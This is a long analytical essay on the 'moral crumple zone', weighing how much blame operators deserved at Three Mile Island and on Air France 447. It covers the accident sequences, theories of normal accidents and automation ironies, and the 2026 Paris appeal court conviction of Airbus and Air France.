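# The moral crumple zone: how human operators come to take the blame for automated systems

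## Automation, operators and the verdict of human error: Three Mile Island, 1979–1996

A moral crumple zone is the position of a human who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrowed the name from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the human protects the technology by absorbing the blame. Elish usually has in mind an operator, the person who runs or watches an automated system when it acts, such as a pilot or a control room worker.

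Whether an operator takes more blame than they should depends on what "responsible" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists liability, blameworthiness, role responsibility and causality among the notions that overlap with moral responsibility. Suppose a technician tests a valve, forgets to reopen it, and a pump burns out. Causal responsibility is how much a person's own choices contributed to the outcome, and the technician has a good deal of it. Role responsibility means the duties a person takes on with a job, which here included reopening the valve. Blameworthiness is whether a person deserves blame, given what they knew and could have done. A technician working from a wrong checklist at the end of a double shift may deserve very little. Legal liability is what the law can make a person or company pay or be punished for, and here it might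 fall on an employer who never touched the valve. People often confuse these notions. The entry singles out the habit of treating responsibility as if it were just liability, but for operators it is more dangerous when people conclude that an operator deserves the blame because she pressed the button.

An automated system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, or can override, what it does. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the person has control. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system who were in the loop but had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often incorrect. It is hard to see how much they could have done.

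### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant stands on the Susquehanna River, ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Its second unit had been in commercial operation for three months when part of its core melted. The unit used two circuits of water. Primary water ran through the reactor core, picked up heat and carried it to the steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. If the primary water could not shed its heat, or if there was too little of it, the core would overheat.

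Elish describes the accident in a few paragraphs and is imprecise about some of the plant's plumbing. The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which John Kemeny chaired, gives a fuller account. The two accounts differ in places that affect how bad the operators look.

At about four in the morning, maintenance workers were trying to clear a clog in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Elish writes that this equipment had caused trouble for weeks and that the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. During the work, the feedwater stopped flowing. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed.

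With the steam generators no longer drawing off heat, pressure in the primary circuit rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank of water with a cushion of steam above it that keeps the circuit at the right pressure. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it jammed open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes. A light on the control panel went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the panel had no light for the valve's actual position.

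Meanwhile the emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically but were pumping against closed valves. Somebody had most likely left the valves shut after a routine test two days earlier. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room showed their position, but the Kemeny Commission found that two lights did. A maintenance tag was hanging over one, and nobody could explain why the crew had missed the other. This finding counts a little against the operators, but one of them found and opened the valves after eight minutes, and the commission judged that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome beyond adding to the confusion.

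The decision that did matter came earlier, about four and a half minutes into the accident, when the operators cut back high-pressure injection, an emergency system that forces water into the primary circuit. They shut off one pump and reduced the other to a small fraction of its flow. Falling pressure had started the system at two minutes, and if they had left it running, it would probably have saved the core. But they could see the water level in the pressuriser climbing. They had no gauge for the water covering the core itself (Elish places the missing gauge on the steam generators), so they assumed that a full pressuriser meant a full system. In this accident the assumption was false, because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up into the pressuriser even as the total amount of water fell. Their training had also drilled them never to let the pressuriser fill completely,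 or "go solid", because without the steam cushion the pressure becomes very hard to control.

The operators had clues that they had it wrong. Pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which pointed to a leak, and the commission thought the crew should have recognised it. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the crew had grown used to high readings there. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was mixing with the water inside them, and the crew turned those off as well.

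In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow credits a new arrival with recognizing the problem about two hours into the accident. Without that insight, he writes, the whole core could have melted. Perrow estimates that more than half of it did, while Elish puts the figure at more than a third. According to Elish, it took over sixteen hours to restore adequate cooling to the reactor. No deaths have been attributed directly to the accident.

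### The verdict

Within two weeks of the accident, on 11 April, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Two months later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, published its own report, and an Associated Press story ran under the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". According to Elish, who collected these headlines, the reporter began by writing that the operators had unwittingly made a small accident much worse because they could not tell what state the reactor was in. The reporter mentioned only in the last lines that control rooms are often badly designed and hard to follow when something goes wrong.

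The Kemeny report, published that autumn, contains a similar sentence. The commissioners wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the major accident would have been "a minor incident". Physics Today covered the report under the headline *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Elish quotes the commissioners' sentence as evidence that even a report that found systemic causes contrasted fallible humans with sound machinery.

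That criticism is a little unfair to the commission. Its report used "people-related problems" to cover failings in the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants, as well as the shortcomings it had found in individuals. It did name inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. But it attributed that action to causes including poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room, and it blamed the utility, its suppliers and the regulator for these. Given these problems, the commissioners thought an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", whether or not operator error explained this particular case.

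The strongest item on their list was an incident eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread the rising pressuriser level and cut back the injection of cooling water, just as the crew at Three Mile Island would. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw what might have happened and urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but none had reached the Three Mile Island operators by March 1979. It is hard to attribute the mistake to either crew's failings when both crews made it in the same situation at different plants.

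Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, complained that the commission had carefully written its report to avoid clear answers, and he pointed to the nuclear industry's relief when it came out. He has a point, because the commission spread fault evenly, and a report that finds fault with everyone puts no one in particular under pressure.

Blame for the accident at Three Mile Island came much more from headlines and reports than from the courts. No operator stood trial. The plant's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox for failing to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse, the manufacturer answered that the operators were at fault, and the two companies settled in 1983. In 1984 the utility, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six more over its leak testing before the accident.

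The operators deserve much less blame than the headlines gave them for shutting off the pumps, the decision that did the damage, because their instruments misled them and they had been trained to do it. They plainly had causal responsibility, which Elish accepts "without a doubt". Twenty years after the accident, the journalist Mike Gray was still telling a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. That is about right as physics, but it leaves out why they did so. Missing the signs of a leak for two hours is harder to excuse, though the hundred alarms partly explain it.

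### Normal accidents

Perrow had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission on the organisational side of the accident. He developed the analysis in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981) and then in a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, a system is complex enough to matter when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order with little slack, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, everyone understands why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly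 coupled.

Perrow argued that in such a system, small failures will now and then combine in ways that no designer or trainer foresaw and get past the safeguards. He called the result a normal accident because the system cannot avoid it, though it may be very rare. He counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the crew could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

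*Accidents, Normal* also suggests why operators are generally the first to be blamed. Perrow thought that the people who investigate accidents usually have a stake in the outcome, since operators can be retrained or replaced, while a faulty design means overhauling the plant. He also thought their method was flawed. Investigators find conditions A and B at the site and conclude that these caused the accident, but nobody visits the plants where A and B were present and nothing happened, so a further condition, C, is never discovered. According to a 2018 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Perrow called "human error" a convenient catch-all for accidents that nobody can explain, and advised that finding the phrase in a report may be a sign that a normal accident has taken place.

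Perrow's theory would clear operators in its pure case, an accident in which nobody, from designer to operator, did anything seriously wrong, but it would clear management too. Few accidents fit this case. Perrow himself did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Even at Three Mile Island, he thought the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. Engineers have objected to the theory's fatalism, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls the theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what designers can do. This objection seems fair, but it does not strengthen the case against operators, since an accident that better design could have prevented is to that extent the designers' responsibility.

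Perrow also saw conflicting demands in the operator's job that nobody had reconciled. Tight coupling requires central control and fixed responses because there is no time to deliberate, but complexity means operators need discretion, since only the people close to the machinery can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. The crew at Three Mile Island had a fixed rule about the pressuriser that was wrong for the situation they faced.

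### The ironies of automation

Perrow's theory is about systems. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined how automation affects the person left in charge of a system. She based the paper, which is only a few pages long, on earlier studies and knowledge of industrial plants rather than a new experiment. Most later discussion of operators draws on it.

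She wrote that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate what they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks with little support for any of them. The job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and people are badly suited to both.

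Operators were expected to monitor the automation, but studies of vigilance going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Alarms can help, but somebody has to notice when they stop working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check in real time that its decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

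People have even more difficulty taking control suddenly after a long time spent only monitoring, which is known as the handoff problem. Bainbridge traced it to the mental picture that someone controlling a plant by hand gradually builds up of what the plant is doing and is about to do. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once when an alarm sounds lacks that picture and must act on minimal information. The fault is also probably an unusual one, since the automation could not handle it.

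Skill loss makes the problem worse. Physical skills fade without use, starting with the fine points of timing. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few moves, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge warned that after long enough spent monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Investigators heard this worry again after Air France 447 crashed in 2009.

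Bainbridge's suggested remedies included some hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and displays that show what the values ought to be. She acknowledged that no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. The simulator on which the Three Mile Island crew trained could not reproduce the conditions they met. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, she thought that only a reliable automatic response would do. She argued that if engineers could not supply one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

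Bainbridge's analysis fits Three Mile Island only in part. The operators had to take over suddenly, at four in the morning with alarms going off everywhere, and they lacked a clear picture of the plant's state. Skill loss explains less, since the unit was three months old and the operators' worst decision followed their training closely. Nor does the accident show that people are simply the weak component. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's idea, arguing that engineers treat human variability as a liability to control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Three Mile Island provides a good example of its value, because someone who had just arrived worked out what the crew had missed.

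A related idea is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides its effects into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a system's wrong directions. The concept only partly fits the Three Mile Island crew. They overrode the automatic injection, which is the opposite of deferring to a machine, but they also trusted an indicator light despite contrary evidence from a hot pipe and a falling pressure reading.

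The bias can also affect the people who assign blame. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. People who trusted the software found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the accounts were wrong.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

By the 1990s software was running much more than power stations, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum was worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody takes the blame. Her essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) defines a person as to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so, and as accountable if they step forward to answer for it. She described four barriers that keep people from stepping forward. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues,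 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates these barriers and updates them for machine learning.

The barrier called "many hands" makes the causes of harm hard to trace. No one person at a company makes every decision about its software. Separate teams build modules that depend on other firms' programs and run on hardware that may itself be at fault. When harm results, the most visible cause is often far from where anyone made the decision. Machine learning involves still more people, because developers now build on models that other companies have trained for general use.

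The barrier that Nissenbaum called "bugs" hides fault because programmers treat errors as "natural hazards of any substantial system" rather than as negligence. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible with time. If a developer promises that a system for detecting skin cancer will be right in 94 per cent of cases, any missed cancer can pass as one of the expected errors.

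People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that other humans played, and blaming the computer gives them such an explanation. She compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

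These barriers largely explain how designers, suppliers and managers drop out of view, but they explain the headlines of 1979 less well. Nissenbaum feared harms for which no one answers, and one of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. At Three Mile Island, many people were involved and the design was poor, yet the newspapers had someone to blame within a fortnight. The scapegoat barrier even describes the opposite case, in which people blame the machine and spare the humans. Nissenbaum described how accountability goes missing, but left open who takes the blame when the public wants an answer anyway. Elish starts from that question. She writes that the moral crumple zone draws attention to the operators who end up filling the gaps in accountability, and does not explain why those gaps arise.

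## Air France 447: from the crash of 2009 to the convictions of 2026

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew. The case against the operators is stronger here than at Three Mile Island in 1979, where instruments gave operators misleading readings for hours. On Flight 447, the false airspeed readings that started the trouble cleared within about a minute and both engines were working normally, but the pilots then held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the water. Yet a court has convicted the manufacturer and the airline, while no company was convicted over the Three Mile Island accident itself.

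The fullest account of the flight is the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, had the flight recorders, which a search team recovered from the seabed in 2011. Elish, who also drew on a magazine article, gives a shorter account that differs in places. For example, she writes that the aircraft met ice about an hour and a half into the flight, but this happened after three hours and forty minutes.

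### Airspeed, control laws and stalls

An airliner's computers calculate its speed from two air pressures. A Pitot probe, a tube that takes in the oncoming air, measures the total pressure. Other sensors on the fuselage measure the static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air. The faster the aircraft flies, the larger the difference between the two. If something blocks the tube, the measured total pressure falls towards the static pressure, and the computers calculate a speed that is much too low. In one BEA example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would display a speed of 97 knots.

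The A330 has three Pitot probes feeding three separate computers, so the aircraft can reject one bad reading that disagrees with two good ones. This works well when one probe breaks, but less well in weather that affects all three. The probes have electric heaters and drain holes, but in some high-altitude clouds, ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe and collect inside it faster than the heater can clear them. The blockage usually disappears after a minute or two.

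The A330 is also a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilot's small sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The rules that turn stick movements into surface movements are called control laws. Under normal law, the computers limit how far the aircraft can pitch and bank, and they prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. But these protections need reliable airspeed data. If the measured airspeeds disagree too much, or the airspeed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. The pilot can still raise and lower the nose in much the same way, but the computers no longer prevent a stall. The pilot gets only a warning, in which a voice repeats the word "stall", followed by a chirping sound and a warning light.

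A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. Beyond that point it loses lift and the aircraft drops, even with the engines near full power. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down. At cruising height and its usual speed, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. The cockpit doesn't display the angle of attack directly, so pilots have to infer it.

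### The last minutes

Three pilots were on board because of the length of the flight. The captain, who was 58 and had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was at the controls and standing in for the captain, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The co-pilot in the left-hand seat was 37 and had more than twice as many hours. They were flying at 35,000 feet in cloud and light turbulence. At about 2:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather on the radar.

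The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight data and the cockpit voice recording.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The probes are icing up. The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the computers switch to alternate law. The aircraft rolls to the right. The flying pilot says that he has the controls and moves the stick back and to the left. |
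| 2:10:10–2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, each time for less than a second. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. The flying pilot makes large sideways movements of the stick and also pulls it back, which raises the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. |
| 2:10:18–2:10:36 | The other co-pilot reads out system messages in no clear order, notices that the aircraft is climbing and asks the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowers the nose, but the aircraft continues to climb, passing 37,000 feet. |
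| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again after 29 seconds. It shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots. The flying pilot keeps pulling back. The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, at an angle of attack of 16 degrees. |
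| 2:11:37 | The other co-pilot says "controls to the left" and takes over. The flying pilot takes control back almost immediately, without announcing it. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. |
| 2:12:02 | The co-pilots say that they have no valid displays. About fifteen seconds later the flying pilot pushes the nose down. The angle of attack decreases, the speeds become valid and the stall warning sounds again. |
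| About 2:13:47 | Both co-pilots move their sidesticks at the same time. The flying pilot tells the other to take the controls. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. The nose is 16 degrees up and the aircraft is falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute. |

The stall warning stopped while the stall was getting worse because the computers turn it off when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. At such low speeds there may not be enough airflow for the angle-of-attack sensors to work, so the designers had the computers treat them as unreliable to avoid false alarms. Flight 447 had pitched up so steeply against the oncoming air that its measured speeds fell below this limit. The crew could therefore correctly push the nose down and hear the warning return. Elish writes that every correcting movement had this effect. The BEA's narrative describes one clear instance, after 2:12:02, though one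 might have been enough to mislead a pilot who already doubted his instruments.

The two sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Elish writes that just over a minute after the autopilot disconnected, one co-pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back, neither aware of the other. The BEA's chronology has them competing for control later, at 2:11:37 and again at about 2:13:47. By 2:11:37 the aircraft had already been stalling for roughly forty seconds, so the separate sticks did not cause the stall. They probably did make it harder for the left-hand pilot to notice that his colleague was still holding the nose up.

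### What the investigators concluded and what the newspapers reported

The BEA states at the front of its report that its investigations "are not intended to apportion blame or liability". Its account of the causes is a sequence of six events. The first is the disagreement between the airspeeds, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, which disconnected the autopilot and led to alternate law. The other five are all about the crew:

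- The flying pilot made inappropriate inputs that destabilised the flight path.
- The crew did not connect the lost airspeeds with the procedure for them.
- The other co-pilot was late to notice the deviation, and the flying pilot did not correct it enough.
- The crew did not recognise that they were approaching a stall and did not react at once.
- The crew never diagnosed the stall, so they did nothing that could have ended it.

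This description of the last minutes is hard to dispute, but it is also easy to read as a verdict, despite what the BEA's investigators wrote at the front of the report. The BEA evidently thought that much besides these three pilots needed fixing. Its 41 recommendations went to regulators and public authorities and covered matters such as pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design, certification, the captain's replacement during rest periods and the way airlines learn from earlier incidents.

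Elish argues that American news outlets reported the verdict on the pilots and left out most of the other findings. Her example is a July 2012 report in which CNN explained that the pilots had not known how to react and quoted the BEA on their "total loss of cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing probes, but not yet on this aircraft. The Associated Press story on Three Mile Island had a similar structure. One CNN report is weak evidence about the coverage as a whole, though, and CNN took its emphasis on the pilots from investigators who had said they were not blaming anyone.

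She contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about the Airbus A320, the first fly-by-wire airliner and a forerunner of the A330. An aviation expert told the paper that the aircraft would be smart enough to protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish sees this as an example of how automation was marketed and reported on, with no thought that the software might fail. Meanwhile, American rules still made the pilot in command responsible for the flight, and regulators certified autopilots on the assumption that a human would take over.

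The expert was mostly right. Under normal law, an Airbus of this kind prevents a pilot from stalling it. But that protection is lost when the airspeed data are lost, often at the same moment that the autopilot disconnects. The crew of Flight 447 had to take over suddenly, and both co-pilots had spent most of their airline careers in aircraft that normally prevented stalls. Bainbridge's handoff problem and her worry about skill loss both fit this crew better than the crew at Three Mile Island.

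### The case against the crew

Unlike the investigators Perrow complained about, the BEA also looked at cases where the same fault had not ended in disaster. It examined thirteen other flights, by five airlines, in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and the stall warning sounded on nine. Every aircraft stayed within its safe range of speeds and angles. Apart from deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude to within about a thousand feet, and all of them got the autopilot back. Five crews chose to descend after a stall warning, roughly the opposite of what the crew of Flight 447 did. On one flight the false readings lasted three minutes and twenty seconds, about seven times as long as on the left-hand display of Flight 447.

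The BEA also simulated the first 54 seconds or so of the emergency and found that the flying pilot's inputs had caused most of the changes in pitch. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would barely have changed. At least at first, he only needed to keep the wings roughly level and wait.

He also came close to recovering. At 2:10:49 the nose had come down to about 6 degrees above the horizon, the rolling was under control and the angle of attack was below 5 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning started and he pulled back. From about 2:11:06 all three airspeed readings were correct, yet he held the nose up while the warning sounded continuously for more than another half a minute. It is hard to blame bad instruments for this part of the flight. The computers, in alternate law, were not overriding him either,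 so although he had a limited understanding of the aircraft, he still had control of it in the ordinary sense.

Still, crews on the other flights had similar trouble, which suggests that the accident was not entirely the work of three unusually poor pilots. None of the thirteen crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, whose first steps pilots were supposed to know by heart, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The BEA also compared statements from crews in seventeen similar events. It found that they had difficulty analysing the situation, that few turned to the procedure, and that many tended to think the stall warning made no sense.

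In November 2003, the crew of another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, lost its airspeed readings after at least two probes iced up. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded by pushing forward hard, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. So pilots before Flight 447 had also pulled back at first, but Flight 447 seems to be the only flight on which a pilot kept pulling back through a continuous stall warning.

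The BEA's specialists on human behaviour centred their work on whether a different crew would have responded in the same way. At Three Mile Island, different operators probably would have, because the operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake. On Flight 447, another crew would probably have missed the procedure and might well have distrusted the warning, but would probably not have held the aircraft in a stall.

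### Training, displays and a known fault

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the fifteen months before the crash. The exercise took place just after take-off, in normal law and without alarms, and rehearsed the pitch and thrust needed to keep climbing. Air France and Airbus considered this the most critical case because the aircraft is near the ground, and no airline can rehearse every phase of flight. But the pilots of Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings at 35,000 feet, in alternate law and with alarms sounding, and a steep climb was the wrong response in that situation.

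The stall exercises that the BEA lists for the two co-pilots come from their original A320 courses, in 1998 and 2004. Their later courses on the A330 and A340 covered only the differences between the types. The rules also did not require any teamwork training for two co-pilots flying without their captain.

The flight director also gave the pilots misleading guidance. It is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main screen that shows how to move the stick to follow a chosen path. The crossbars need valid speeds, so they disappeared when the probes iced up and then came back several times. They were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute for ten seconds from 2:10:26, and for 1,400 feet a minute from 2:10:47 until 2:11:40. For nearly all of the long stall warning, the pilots therefore had a visual instruction to climb while a voice warned of a stall. The procedure required the crew to switch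 the crossbars off, but they did not. No recorder can show whether the flying pilot was following the crossbars, but the BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload favoured what they saw over what they heard.

Blocked probes also lower the displayed altitude, by about 300 feet on this aircraft, which may help explain why the pilot first pulled back. Around the time the long stall warning began, an arrow on the speed display may have shown the aircraft accelerating, and many pilots regard flying too fast as a serious danger. None of this makes pulling back correct, but it makes it easier to see why someone might have thought the stall warning was the false signal.

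The companies knew about the fault before the crash. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s. Seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning, and two of the captains added that the failure could be destabilising because a crew had to make sense of so much at once. After the crash, the airline found six more incidents in its flight data.

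In September and October 2008, Air France asked Airbus what was causing the incidents and whether a newer version of the probe, made by the French company Thales, would solve them. Airbus answered that ice crystals were probably blocking the probes, that the newer version was designed for heavy rain and was unlikely to help much with ice, and that nothing could remove the risk completely. In November the airline suggested switching to another manufacturer's probes. After two more incidents in March 2009, it asked Airbus again on 3 April for a lasting solution. On 15 April, less than seven weeks before the crash, Airbus reported that tests by Thales now showed the newer probe to be significantly better, and offered Air France a trial of it.

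The probes had met the certification rules, which called for protection against supercooled water at up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Flight 447 met ice crystals at 35,000 feet. Airbus had rated the sudden loss of airspeed as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. According to the BEA, this rating assumed that airlines trained their crews in the procedure, but the training these pilots received dealt with the fault only shortly after take-off.

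The pilot at the controls deserves some blame, and more than the operators at Three Mile Island do. His first reaction is easy to understand. Holding the nose up through 54 seconds of warning is much harder to excuse, even with the misleading crossbars, and his colleagues were slow to stop him. But the whole emergency lasted four minutes and twenty-three seconds. Airbus and Air France had more than a year to act after the first of the nine reports, with engineers to study the problem and meetings to discuss it, and without alarms sounding. By October 2008 Airbus understood the probable cause. Given what each party knew and had time to do, the companies' failure looks worse.

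### Dismissal, acquittal and conviction

The French courts took a long time to reach a similar view. On 29 August 2019 the investigating judges dismissed the case, but on 12 May 2021 a chamber of the Paris appeal court overruled them and sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The pilots had died and could not be tried, but their conduct was central to the case because the companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

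On 17 April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It accepted that they had made errors of "imprudence", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), but found no indisputable causal link between these and the crash. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed against the acquittal ten days later. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that they did so to let the appeals procedure run its full course.

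By the second trial, which ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, the prosecutors had changed their position and were asking for convictions and the maximum fine. On 21 May 2026 the court convicted Airbus and Air France, fined them the maximum of 225,000 euros each, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings.

The court described its findings in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues*, a list of the faults it had identified. It found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways:

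- **Cockpit messages.** Airbus should have added a general message that explained the origin of the failure within the first seconds. It should have done so after the first incidents in which all three probes were affected.
- **Stall recovery.** Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court thought that the procedure would have enabled the crew to react properly, and experts had told it that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
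- **Severity rating.** Airbus underestimated the failure by keeping it at "major". A rating of "dangerous" could have led the European regulator to order changes to procedures and training, and would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
- **Information.** Airbus had the means to warn airlines, and through them the pilots, but its silences and delays held up essential decisions about training.

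The court found two faults in Air France:

- **Training.** The airline had not trained its crews for the situation that Flight 447 met, and the training it did provide was unsuitable.
- **Learning from incidents.** The airline took too little account of what its crews had gone through in 2008 and 2009, handled their safety reports badly and failed to give pilots information they needed.

The Cour d'appel de Paris said of each fault, in the same words, that it had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. The trial court had not found this causal link. The defence had argued that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the accident and so broke the chain of causation. The appeal court wrote that it did not share this analysis at all and that the evidence did not support it.

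This reasoning holds even if the pilots flew badly. Most of the faults on the list are things that Airbus or Air France failed to show, teach or tell the pilots, and these failures caused harm because the pilots then reacted wrongly. The pilots' errors are therefore part of the chain of causes between the companies' faults and the crash, rather than a break in it. This seems right for such accidents in general, because a company that puts someone in a position where a mistake is likely can't reasonably use the mistake as proof that it did not contribute to the outcome.

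It is less clear that better preparation would certainly have saved Flight 447. Thirteen other crews, four of them from Air France, had coped without a special message or a better procedure, which suggests that preparation wasn't all that mattered. But a crew that had practised a stall at high altitude would surely have had a better chance of recognising one. Two French courts reached opposite conclusions on causation, and neither was obviously unreasonable.

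DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the appeal court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes more sense as a statement about legal liability, since the companies were the only defendants. Their faults contributed only indirectly to the crash, so the phrase overstates their part in causing it.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) said the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position the prosecutors had taken at those stages. It did not mention that the prosecutors had since changed their position. Air France noted that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", which is true, although the appeal court had reversed the dismissal in 2021.

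Lawyers warned that the appeals could take years, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Alain Jakubowicz, who represents families of the victims, did not rule out another full trial if the Court of Cassation found fault with the verdict.

### What the ruling does to Elish's example

When Elish published her paper in 2019, Flight 447 fitted her argument well. The investigators had listed five failings of the crew, the press had repeated them, and in August of that year the judges dismissed the case against the companies. The 2026 ruling fits it less well, because blaming the crew no longer protected the companies, at least in court.

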